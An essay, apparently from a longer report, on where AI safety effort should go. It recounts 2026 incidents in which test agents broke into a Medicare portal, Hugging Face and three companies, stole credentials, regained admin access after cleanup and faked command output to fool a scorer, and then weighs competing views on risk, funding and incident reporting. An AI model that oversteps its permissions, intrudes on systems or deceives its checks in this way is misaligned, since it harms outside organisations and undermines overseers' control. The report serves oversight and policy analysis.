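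Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages released in parliament. Early on 19 June, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and found a way to run commands on the server. It copied internal files and unpublished statistics. The defence minister said the portal held no individual medical histories or bank details (quoted in Jose and Thomas, *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*, 2026).

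The government's own systems never detected the breach, and nobody else noticed it for almost two months. OpenAI found it by 12 August, in a review of old training and test runs that it had begun after the Hugging Face attack. It emailed the agency that runs the portal on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, using an address for security tip-offs from the public. Staff there first saw the email the next afternoon, and the prime minister's office heard nine days after it arrived. The public learned of the breach on 24 September. OpenAI attributed the delay after August to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

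OpenAI first said by email that it had found no evidence that the agent accessed credentials. In a later statement, quoted by IT-Online, it said the agent did retrieve some. The later version is probably more accurate because the company had more time to investigate, but the change is a reason not to rely on the first account of any incident.

OpenAI apologised and promised stronger safeguards in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the incident. One recommendation, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is to consider requiring companies to report AI safety incidents within a fixed time. The government didn't publish the review's findings, so outsiders can't check the basis for the recommendations.

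The prime minister called the breach "unacceptable" in September, and HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that he had called it minor by November. Both descriptions seem fair, since the agent did little damage but should not have been there.

### Three companies that weren't in the exercise

OpenAI's disclosure in July prompted Anthropic to check 141,006 of its own past test runs. In six of them, Claude models had broken into a total of three real organisations, the first in April. The models were playing capture the flag, an exercise in which they had to break into a fictional network and find a hidden piece of data. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them access. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the outside company running the exercises, had noticed the mistake.

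In the most serious case, the fictional company shared its name with a real one. Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't reach the fictional target, found the real company online and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Another model, Mythos 5, published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems before the hosting site removed it. One system belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials collected there to go further into that company's network. A third model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded the application was real.

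Anthropic halted its hacking tests on 23 July, found the three cases the next day, notified the organisations on 27 July and told the public on 30 July. Hamit (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* that two of the organisations hadn't noticed anything, and that Anthropic was still trying to reach the third. The company promised to monitor test records more closely and check its partners' systems more strictly.

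Of the five organisations in these three cases, only Hugging Face is known to have discovered the intrusion on its own, so surveys of companies may miss many incidents like these.

### Five parts of a loss of control

A loss-of-control scenario usually combines several kinds of behaviour. The table compares the three cases with five of its parts.

| Part of the scenario | Hugging Face | Medicare portal | Anthropic's tests |
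|---|---|---|---|
| Acting beyond instructions | Observed | Observed | Disputed |
| Coordination between agents | Observed | Not reported | Not reported |
| Deception | Observed against the scorer, rare against people | Not reported | Not reported against Anthropic's staff |
| Lasting control | Not observed, though agents regained access after a rebuild | Not observed | Not observed |
| Irreversible harm | None on a large scale | None on a large scale | None on a large scale |

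The dispute over Anthropic's tests is about what the instructions allowed. The models were told to break into systems, with no limits on where to look. Financial Express' *How Anthropic’s Claude AI ‘gained unauthorised access’ to 3 organisations* quotes the company as saying that "the models did what their evaluation asked", mostly while wrongly believing that the targets were part of the exercise. That is a good defence for most of the runs, but a weaker one for two of the four Opus runs, in which the model noted that the target company appeared to be real, reasoned that it must still be part of the exercise and carried on. The third model stopped when it faced much the same situation.

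In the Hugging Face case, the agents' deception was deliberate but mostly aimed at a machine. More than 7% of the records that Greenblatt describes contained faked output, where an agent appeared to run one command while running another. The fakes the investigators saw were all obvious tests of the method. Agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people, and a typical example of the worst cases was a malicious code change with a misleading description. OpenAI also found little evidence that agents tried to get past human reviewers. But people read the scores, so an agent that fools the scorer can also mislead people without trying to.

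Of the elements missing from the Hugging Face case, lasting control came closest to happening. OpenAI's engineers believed they had dealt with the problem on 6 July, but two days later agents were online again. On 19 July, agents running a different model found keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator rights. Staff had to delete 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. But once OpenAI decided to shut the model down, it did so within days, and neither its report nor METR's summary describes agents resisting.

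The harm was also limited. Hugging Face can replace stolen passwords but can't undo the copying of its code, so some of the harm is permanent in a narrow sense. But nothing in these cases came close to the irreversible harm that specialists worry about, such as people permanently losing the ability to correct the systems they depend on.

### The case for ordinary failures

Many security professionals would recognise most of these weaknesses. Hugging Face users had left login details in public. Many of OpenAI's agents shared one set of credentials, and an alarm went off without anyone stopping the test. The Medicare portal let a stranger run commands on its server. Kumari's *Anthropic says its AI models breached three companies during security tests* describes how the models got in through weak passwords and pages that required no password. A human hacker, or a much simpler program, could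 have used many of the same gaps.

On this view, the setup is enough to explain the models' conduct. OpenAI and Anthropic told them to hack, rewarded success and left a way out. Anthropic called its three cases closer to an "operational failure" than to misalignment. IANS, a firm that advises security teams, focuses on gaps in OpenAI's monitoring and governance in *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026). One of Hugging Face's investigators told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved fairly cautiously.

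Someone who held this view at the start of 2026 would have predicted that agents would cause trouble wherever permissions were loose, mostly through familiar weaknesses, and that fixing those weaknesses would end the trouble. The prediction fits Anthropic's cases well, though this is also the interpretation most favorable to Anthropic's models. It fits the Hugging Face case less well, because OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it had found in early July and the agents got out again through a different, previously unknown flaw.

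### The case for goal-directed conduct

The other view is based on what the agents did when something blocked them. The agent that left the first note was looking for a missing file. The Medicare agent was looking for a spending figure, and nobody had told it to hack anything. The ExploitGym agents were trying to pass a hacking test. Although their tasks were quite different, agents sought similar things, such as wider access and other people's credentials. This is the instrumental convergence that specialists had described long before any system showed it on this scale.

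OpenAI's report also suggests how the behaviour developed. In one training task, an agent had to save a social media post with a particular time on it, but its tools couldn't set the time. It took control of the machine it was running on, changed the time and earned the reward. This kind of probing became more common over one of the training runs behind the research model. Training had repeatedly rewarded the agents for getting round obstacles, so this could happen without any secret plan on their part.

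Someone who held this view would have predicted that agents with different tasks would seek similar kinds of access, that they would do so more often when a task was hard and they had longer to work on it, and that some would try to hide their actions from whatever was checking them. All three happened. For example, tasks that no model has solved make up 22% of ExploitGym but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

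People who held the same view would also have predicted that agents would try to avoid being switched off, but there is no report of that. Some agents ended their own runs to learn something about the scorer that would help the other agents. So the cases support the idea that capable agents pursue a goal past the limits people set, but they don't show agents protecting themselves or pursuing aims unrelated to the task.

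Both forecasts are easy to write in hindsight. Few people on either side had put a probability on anything this specific, so neither side can claim to have predicted it precisely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* had already warned that models find loopholes in tests, which is some evidence that specialists expected this kind of behaviour.

Both views can be right about the same event, since a break-in needs an opening and something that looks for one. Bad configuration explains most of what happened in Anthropic's tests. Goal-directed conduct explains much more in the Hugging Face case, which OpenAI concluded was as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. The Medicare breach falls in between. The portal was badly protected, but the agent got in only after several refusals, and most people researching skin medicines would have given up.

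Other companies' models have behaved this way too. The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* reports that Google's Gemini also got into several systems by guessing login details. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies and wants companies to log them and investigate what in a model's training led to the worst ones.

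### How much carries over to ordinary use?

All the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran without the safeguards that OpenAI puts on its products. Most used a research model that OpenAI had trained to be unusually persistent and never meant to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, accounted for only about 5% of the activity and ran with reduced safeguards. An ordinary customer's agent is therefore much less likely to behave this way.

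OpenAI tried to measure the difference in early experiments by running ExploitGym with the instructions and software that surround its models in ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming tool. The models' tendency to attack systems outside the test fell by a factor of more than 100. A second OpenAI model, which reviews risky actions before Codex carries them out, would have flagged most of the dangerous steps.

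A hundredfold drop is a big improvement, but the number of remaining attempts depends on how many agents are running. As an invented example, suppose safeguards cut the share of agents that try to break into something when given an impossible task from 5% to 0.05%. If a million agents a day met such a task, 500 would still try. Most everyday tasks give an agent far less reason to hack than ExploitGym does.

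The drop may also be smaller outside OpenAI's products. The online shop's refund agent runs on the shop's own instructions, so the engineer can't assume that results from ChatGPT or Codex apply to it. She can test the agent by giving it a refund it can't complete, such as one for an order that doesn't exist, and seeing whether it reports the problem or starts trying other tools.

The Medicare case is the closest to ordinary use, because an analyst in any health department might ask an agent the same question about skin medicines. However, the model was experimental and lacked the full safeguards.

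The agents' break-ins were real, even though they happened during tests. Hugging Face and the Australian government hadn't agreed to take part, and no setting in a customer's product would have protected them. Because the tests used reduced safeguards, these cases are a poor guide to how often a customer's agent will misbehave.

### Have practitioners changed their minds?

There is little evidence that scenarios once called speculative have happened in real systems. The most relevant figures come from Trellix's survey of 600 security chiefs. In that survey, 78% counted AI agents and machine identities (the accounts that software uses to log in) as insider risks, but careless staff caused more incidents than AI.

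The 78% probably reflects a familiar worry about access rather than a shift toward the specialists' view. An insider risk is anyone or anything with legitimate access that could do damage from within. The shop's refund agent would count because it can send money, even if the only thing it ever does wrong is misread orders. A security chief could give that answer without believing that an agent might pursue a goal past its limits. To show that practitioners had changed their minds, Trellix would need answers to the same question from before the incidents.

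The finding about careless staff doesn't contradict the specialists either, because it is about how often things go wrong, not how bad the rare cases could be.

O'Reilly surveyed security professionals in September, two months after the Hugging Face attack, but they worried most about data leaks and unchecked AI output. If the attack had transformed how practitioners think, an agent breaking out of its limits might have ranked higher, though the ranking also depends on which options the survey offered.

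Practitioners may have good reason to keep their old priorities. Few of them run hacking tests on unreleased models, and they already knew the attack's most practical lessons for them, about shared credentials and ignored alarms. The clearest changes have come from people closer to the incidents. Anthropic searched its old test records only after OpenAI's disclosure, OpenAI found the Medicare breach only because of the Hugging Face attack, and Australia began planning new rules for AI companies after learning that an AI company's agent had been inside a government server.

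## Where should safety effort go?

A company or government that wants to make AI safer has to decide how to divide its spending between faults that happen every day and disasters that may never happen. Some researchers would start by strengthening the defences around systems people already use. Others think this would leave too little time to prepare for far more capable AI.

### Starting from deployment

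Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the fullest case for starting with ordinary use. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world gradually as people and institutions adapted. They think most of AI's risks come from how people deploy it, so most of the defences should focus on deployment.

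Narayanan and Kapoor use phishing as an example. A model asked to write a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish a marketing campaign from a scam, because only the sender knows the rest of the plan. If the AI company trains the model to refuse, honest marketers lose out too. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training work whether a person or a model wrote the message. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same defences to help against a misaligned system, since better computer security keeps out an intruder whatever its aims.

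They also expect dangerous systems to fail early. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them, its owner would shut it down and have it redesigned long before anyone let it make important decisions. The online shop's engineer can also catch failures early if she has her agent suggest refunds for a few months before she lets it pay them. A system might, however, behave well only until it had enough power to do otherwise. Narayanan and Kapoor treat this kind of deception as an engineering problem and expect advances in AI to make it easier to detect.

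"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that its true probability might be zero and that research could show whether it is. The asteroid YR4 was a risk of this kind. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled whether it was on course. By contrast, if an analyst gives nuclear war a 10% chance in the next decade, more observation probably won't settle the question, because the outcome depends on decisions nobody has made yet.

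Narayanan and Kapoor warn against drastic policies based on speculative risks. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have no past cases to count and no precise model, so their estimates can differ by orders of magnitude. Some governments might try to restrict powerful AI to a few organisations, for example by requiring licences or banning open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Many products would then depend on the same few models, and a single flaw could affect them all.

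Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience, which means preparing to limit the damage when something goes wrong. Early warning systems, whistleblower protection, and government staff who understand AI would all be useful whether or not AI becomes very dangerous.

The break-ins of 2026 only partly fit this view, because they happened during training and testing, before most of these defences would start.

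### Six ways to cause harm

Past incidents give some support to starting with deployment. In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, Hoffmann (2025) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) identified six ways AI leads to harm, based on more than 200 cases from the AI Incident Database.

| Mechanism | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | A developer builds a system to do harm | "Nudify" apps make sexual images of people without their consent |
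| Misuse | A user does harm with a system meant for something else | People on the forum 4chan used ElevenLabs' software to make hateful recordings in celebrities' voices |
| Attack on an AI system | An attacker makes the system misbehave | Users wrote prompts that got ChatGPT to explain how to commit crimes |
| AI failure | The system makes errors or is biased | An algorithm in Arkansas miscalculated care hours for more than 19% of people in a home-care programme |
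| Failure of human oversight | People accept a bad output | Reviewers accepted a voice-recognition system's accusations of cheating, and the UK cancelled thousands of visas |
| Integration harm | The system works as intended but has harmful side effects | Starbucks' scheduling software gave staff constantly changing shifts, often at short notice |

Each mechanism needs a different remedy. In the visa case, the software flagged 97% of recordings from an English test as suspicious, a rate so high that the software was probably broken. Two reviewers had to agree before a result became invalid, yet reviewers still invalidated more than half of the tests. More accurate software would have helped, and so would checking the overall numbers. In Arkansas, neither the agency nor the supplier found the error until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the software, so Hoffmann recommends complaint procedures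 in which a person reviews the decision.

Integration harm is the easiest to miss because nothing has broken. Chicago's police installed a system that listens for gunfire. It sent officers out about 70 times a day, and they then responded more slowly to emergency calls. Similarly, if the shop closed its phone line because its agent handled every refund correctly, customers who can't use the chat would have nobody to ask.

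Hoffmann also classified a random sample of 200 incidents. AI failures contributed to 89 of them, more than any other mechanism. In 48 incidents she couldn't tell harm by design from misuse, because the public didn't know which model was involved.

She concludes that the risk of harm "correlates only weakly with model capabilities", but she didn't calculate a correlation, which would require a capability score for each system and a record of how much people used it. Her evidence is the many cases in which simple, single-purpose systems did harm. A law covering only the most powerful models would therefore miss many harmful systems, including the Arkansas algorithm. Powerful models may still be more dangerous than simple ones, which have been in use for much longer and so have had more time to do harm. Past incidents also can't show what more capable systems will do.

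### Can speculative risks wait?

The main reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The project's members wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon far surpasses people. They expect AI to start improving itself in a rapid loop within two to ten years.

The AI Futures Project first objects that speculative risks don't form a separate category. Forecasters also disagree about nuclear war, which is Narayanan and Kapoor's example of a risk that isn't speculative. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 were below 16% and a quarter were above 40%. Two teams of skilled forecasters differed tenfold on the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war. The AI Futures Project adds that Narayanan and Kapoor take seriously the danger of AI eroding social trust, though nobody has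 a precise model of how that might happen either.

The second objection is that a risk can deserve attention even if it might turn out to be zero. In early March 2020, the economist Tyler Cowen contrasted people who extrapolated the new coronavirus's rapid growth and expected a pandemic with people who thought very bad outcomes were unlikely because the world seldom changes so fast. The AI Futures Project compares the second group to people who dismiss speculative risks, and warns against treating a situation as certainly safe just because it is very uncertain. Covid favors this argument because the pandemic did happen. The project partly acknowledges this by mentioning the 1910 scare over Halley's Comet, which came to nothing.

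The objection to ignoring such risks is sound, and it does not depend on Covid. If a yearly risk is equally likely to be zero or 2%, anyone who has to act today should treat it like a risk known to be 1%. The difference is that research could show whether the uncertain risk is zero or 2%, and so prevent wasted effort. A speculative risk is therefore worth studying and should not be ignored just because it is speculative.

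Narayanan and Kapoor say that if AI is a normal technology, dangers such as inequality and mass surveillance matter far more than catastrophic ones. But they also want more research on risks, and they want governments to be ready to change course. The AI Futures Project takes them to mean that governments should ignore catastrophic misalignment, but they never say this, and the Project acknowledges that it is its own interpretation.

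A deeper disagreement is about how long ordinary defences will work. The AI Futures Project agrees that people should control AI systems through monitoring and security while those systems are roughly as capable as people. It thinks such controls would fail against something much more capable, just as a good password offers little protection against a determined intelligence agency. Safety would then depend on whether the system was trying to cause harm.

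The two sides also make different assumptions about who adopts AI. Narayanan and Kapoor point to hospitals and courts, which are slow to trust new software. The AI Futures Project replies that the least cautious users determine how fast AI spreads. Its example is Grok, the chatbot built into X, which called itself "MechaHitler" after an update the project describes as untested. X restored it after a short break, and millions of people kept using it.

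Finally, the AI Futures Project argues that waiting is harmful even if the danger is decades away. Doctors prescribed antibiotics too freely for years, and some bacteria now resist almost all of them. Starting early is less useful if nobody knows what to prepare for, which is why governments face the evidence dilemma. But some preparations, such as training government staff to test AI models, take years and don't depend on the details.

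### Does talk of extinction drown out nearer dangers?

Warnings about extinction might also make people take other dangers less seriously. In *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, Carlini (2025) writes that many reasonable researchers he talks to find such warnings too much like science fiction, and so also dismiss risks that may be only a few years away. Carlini studies attacks on AI, and he wrote the essay in the week between leaving Google and joining Anthropic.

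The nearer risks he describes include scam emails tailored to each victim, mass surveillance and widespread job losses. He also worries about small mistakes that add up. If a billion dollars of harm were spread over a few hundred million people, each would lose only a few dollars, so few would complain. In one of his invented examples, which could happen at the online shop, people find a way to trick a customer-service chatbot into giving refunds, then order expensive goods in bulk.

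Carlini would start with these risks because he thinks extinction is less likely and would come later. An AI system able to kill everyone would have to be very capable, so less capable systems would probably do serious damage first. If governments learned to deal with that damage, they could extend the same policies to the worst cases. He admits that this fails if AI goes from generally capable to superhuman within days or weeks, because nobody would have time to react. It could also fail if governments did nothing about the early damage.

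Carlini's evidence that extreme warnings backfire comes from his own conversations. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested a related idea in three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. People read news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which still worried them more.

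This is good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction argument, in which readers have a limited amount of worry to divide among risks. It doesn't test Carlini's version, because the participants weren't AI researchers deciding which risks to take seriously. Also, although people can worry about two risks without worrying less about either, a research funder can't spend the same dollar on both.

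The two sides disagree even about where researchers' effort goes now. Narayanan and Kapoor say AI safety research focuses heavily on harmful capabilities, and they want more work on questions such as how criminals actually use AI. The AI Futures Project replies that papers on concerns such as bias and fairness outnumber those on catastrophic misalignment by at least ten to one at major AI conferences.

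The project also compares staff numbers. Microsoft reported more than 400 people working on responsible AI in 2024, while the project estimates that all companies together had about 125 researchers on catastrophic misalignment. The second number is a rough estimate based on a 2022 projection of 500 such researchers worldwide by 2025, a quarter of them at companies. Even if both numbers are right, they don't show which field needs more people, because that depends on how much one more researcher could achieve in each.

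### What the two sides agreed on

In July 2025, CSET held a two-day workshop where Carlini, Kapoor and a member of the *AI 2027* team looked for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Carlini then drafted a joint statement, which Narayanan, Kapoor and three *AI 2027* authors revised. Asterisk published it that November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

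They agreed that nobody has solved alignment and that tests often fail to detect misaligned behaviour. They therefore want people to treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and never give one so much power that misalignment could cause a catastrophe. They say current AI shouldn't control critical systems such as nuclear weapons or data centres on its own. They also support independent audits, stronger protection for whistleblowers, and government experts who can follow what AI companies are doing.

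The remaining dispute is mostly about strong AGI, meaning AI that can learn, adapt and work on its own at least as well as the best people. Both sides think AI will be a fairly normal technology until strong AGI arrives, and that its arrival within the next decade would not be normal at all. The three *AI 2027* authors gave median arrival dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. They also think other controls can provide much of the protection if alignment fails, whereas the *AI 2027* authors expect those controls to fail once AI becomes far more capable than people.

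New evidence may not settle this disagreement soon. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, written after OpenAI released GPT-5, Narayanan and Kapoor observe that contradictory worldviews can each seem obviously true to those who hold them. Better test scores won't settle it, because both sides said AI might match or beat experts on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028. The two sides planned to develop measures that would show which future is coming. In May 2026, Thompson's *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* still described whether AI is normal as the fundamental question.

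### How to spend $10 million

A funder has to decide before that question is settled. Suppose, for illustration, that everyday faults in AI systems cost a country $500 million a year, and a $10 million programme would cut that cost by 10%. The programme would save $50 million a year.

The same $10 million could go towards preventing a disaster that would cost $100 billion. If the disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, the expected loss is $1 billion a year. The programme would have to cut the risk by 5%, from 1% to 0.95%, to save as much as the everyday programme. If the yearly chance is only 0.1%, the expected loss is $100 million, and the programme would have to cut the risk by half. In general:

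Required cut in risk = yearly saving from the everyday programme ÷ (yearly probability of disaster × loss)

If the chance is below 0.05% a year, even a programme that removed the risk completely would save less than the everyday one.

People who think disaster is likely can therefore justify funding a programme that reduces the risk only slightly. The Delphi panel's average estimate for dangerous capabilities was a 21.5% chance of catastrophe over about five years, or 4.7% a year if the risk is constant. If each catastrophe cost $100 billion, cutting that risk by about 1.1% would be enough to justify the spending. This is only a rough conversion because the panel also counted non-financial harms.

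However, whether money is well spent depends on how much it would reduce each risk, and a high probability doesn't show that a programme would reduce the risk at all. A funder could be right that disaster has a 1% chance each year and still waste $10 million on research that changes nothing, while another who puts the chance at 0.1% might have found a cheap way to remove most of it. The surveys of practitioners and specialists cover what people worry about, what has gone wrong, or how likely a disaster is, but not how much a programme would reduce the risk.

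The Delphi panel came closest to estimating the effect of safety spending. It estimated that "pragmatic mitigations" would cut the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities by about 44%. But that estimate covers efforts by companies and governments in general, with no costs attached, so it can't show what one $10 million programme would do.

Past results won't show much about whether the second programme works either. The shop's engineer can count wrong refunds before and after she changes something, but cutting the annual risk of disaster from 1% to 0.95% would prevent one disaster every 2,000 years on average, which is too few to detect by counting. Funders have to rely on indirect signs, such as whether a new safeguard stops attacks in a test.

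The best use of the first $10 million may also differ from the best use of the next. Suppose the first programme against everyday harms fixes the easy problems and saves $50 million, a second would save only $15 million, and a programme against disaster would save $20 million. A funder who can pay for two programmes would save the most by funding one of each, for a total of $70 million. So a funder could support both kinds without believing that they are equally important.

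The shop keeps whatever it saves by preventing wrong refunds. It has little reason to fund work that prevents a $100 billion disaster, even if that work is excellent value for the country, because almost all of the benefit goes to other people. The same is true of an AI company, to a lesser degree. This supports the Delphi panel's view that governments bear much of the responsibility.

### Measures that serve both concerns

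Some measures reduce both everyday harm and severe risks, which makes them attractive to anyone unsure how likely a disaster is. Suppose a third programme cuts everyday harm by 8% and the risk of disaster by 2%.

| $10 million programme | Yearly saving if disaster has a 1% chance | Yearly saving if disaster has a 0.1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts everyday harm by 10% | $50 million | $50 million |
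| Cuts disaster risk by 5% | $50 million | $5 million |
| Cuts everyday harm by 8% and disaster risk by 2% | $60 million | $42 million |

The third programme is the best choice at 1% and a good second choice at 0.1%. With other figures, it might not be the best choice in either case, so a measure isn't good value just because it helps with both.

Limited permissions are probably the clearest real example. If the shop's agent can't open the customer database, it can't leak the database by mistake, and a thief can't talk it into doing so. An agent that begins to pursue a goal past its limits also has access to less. But the limits fail if the agent can find someone else's password.

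**Action logs** let the engineer find out why a refund went wrong and, after a break-in, let an investigator reconstruct what an agent did. They help only if someone reads them and the agent can't change them.

**A tested shutdown** would let the shop stop overpaying customers within seconds. The engineer should test it while payments are going out, which would expose the delay in her current stop button. For a more capable agent, the test should also check that no copies keep running and that the agent can't get back in. Similarly, new financial rules after the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, included circuit breakers that halt trading.

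**Incident reporting** can warn other businesses about a trick that also works on their agents. It can also alert AI companies to dangerous behaviour, as when Anthropic searched its old test runs after reading about OpenAI's agents. Narayanan and Kapoor support incident reporting, as does the AI Futures Project.

Limiting an AI's permissions can require very different work in shops and in AI companies' laboratories. A $500 cap on refunds does nothing to stop a research model from reaching the internet during a test, so funding better controls in shops may not make the laboratories safer.

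Other measures serve only one concern. Teaching the refund agent to read British dates will prevent many wrong refunds, but it won't prevent a catastrophe. Asking Starbucks staff what they need before changing their shifts is also unlikely to prevent one. By contrast, research on supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors does little for today's refund agent. Both sides of the 2025 debate want governments to watch for AI companies secretly using AI to make their models much more capable, but this would also do little for the refund agent.

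A few measures may help with one concern and make the other worse. Narayanan and Kapoor favour open-weight models because they spread power and let more people build defences, but they accept that this could make a superintelligent system harder to control. The AI Futures Project replies that hardly any safety group wants to ban open models without also restricting large companies. It thinks limits on these companies could reduce both the concentration of power and the risk of misalignment.

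### What incident monitoring lacks

To compare programmes, funders need to know which harms are getting worse. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) report interviews held between January and April 2026 with 42 AI risk and safety professionals from industry, government, civil society and research. People in all four groups wanted to know which harms are becoming more frequent or severe, and which matter for their own work.

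The researchers also sent out a questionnaire, which 44 people answered, including 29 who had taken part in the consultation. Nine in ten said the project's aims were "needed" or "greatly needed", and 95% said they would use other people's results if the methods were sound. These answers probably overstate demand, because the researchers were asking about their own project, and people who thought it pointless had little reason to take part.

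Mengesha and colleagues themselves identify several gaps. The most basic is that incident databases don't record exposure, the number of times a system is used. Standard definitions are also missing, so the researchers suggest writing every question in the same form. For the shop, the question might be, "Among refund requests that the agent handles without a clerk, how many lead to a payment to the wrong person each year?"

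They tried this on conversations in which people in the US told a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. A bad response was one that encouraged these thoughts or failed to discourage them.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 |
| Estimated conversations | 4 million | 12 million |
| Estimated conversations with a bad response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
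| Share with a bad response | 60% | 33% |

On these estimates, the share of conversations with a bad response fell by almost half, so the chatbots became safer per conversation. The number of bad responses still rose by about two-thirds, and more people got one. Both changes matter, but someone who saw only the database would think the problem had become six times worse.

The estimates are fragile because they rely heavily on OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT and assume that other chatbots and their users are similar. Under the researchers' assumptions about error, there was a 59% chance that use had risen while harm per conversation fell, a 10% chance that both had risen, and a 32% chance that the trend was too uncertain to classify.

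Reporting laws fill few of these gaps. The European Union's AI Act has rules on reporting serious incidents, but the reports go to different authorities, and nobody has to combine or publish them. California's law, and New York's from 2027, apply to a handful of developers of the most advanced models. They cover catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control, and don't require reports to be published. A wrong refund would almost certainly fall outside all three laws. As of May 2026, the researchers found no other jurisdiction that required reports of AI incidents or encouraged voluntary ones.

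Monitoring is weakest for deliberate attacks. When Mengesha and colleagues applied their method to cyberattacks and deepfake scams, they couldn't tell whether either was getting worse. Attackers don't report their attempts, and most targets of failed attacks don't report them either. Better incident counts may therefore help least with malicious use, which was the most common concern among the specialists on the Delphi panel.

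For ordinary faults, the missing number of uses often already exists in a company's own records, such as those of the shop's payment system.
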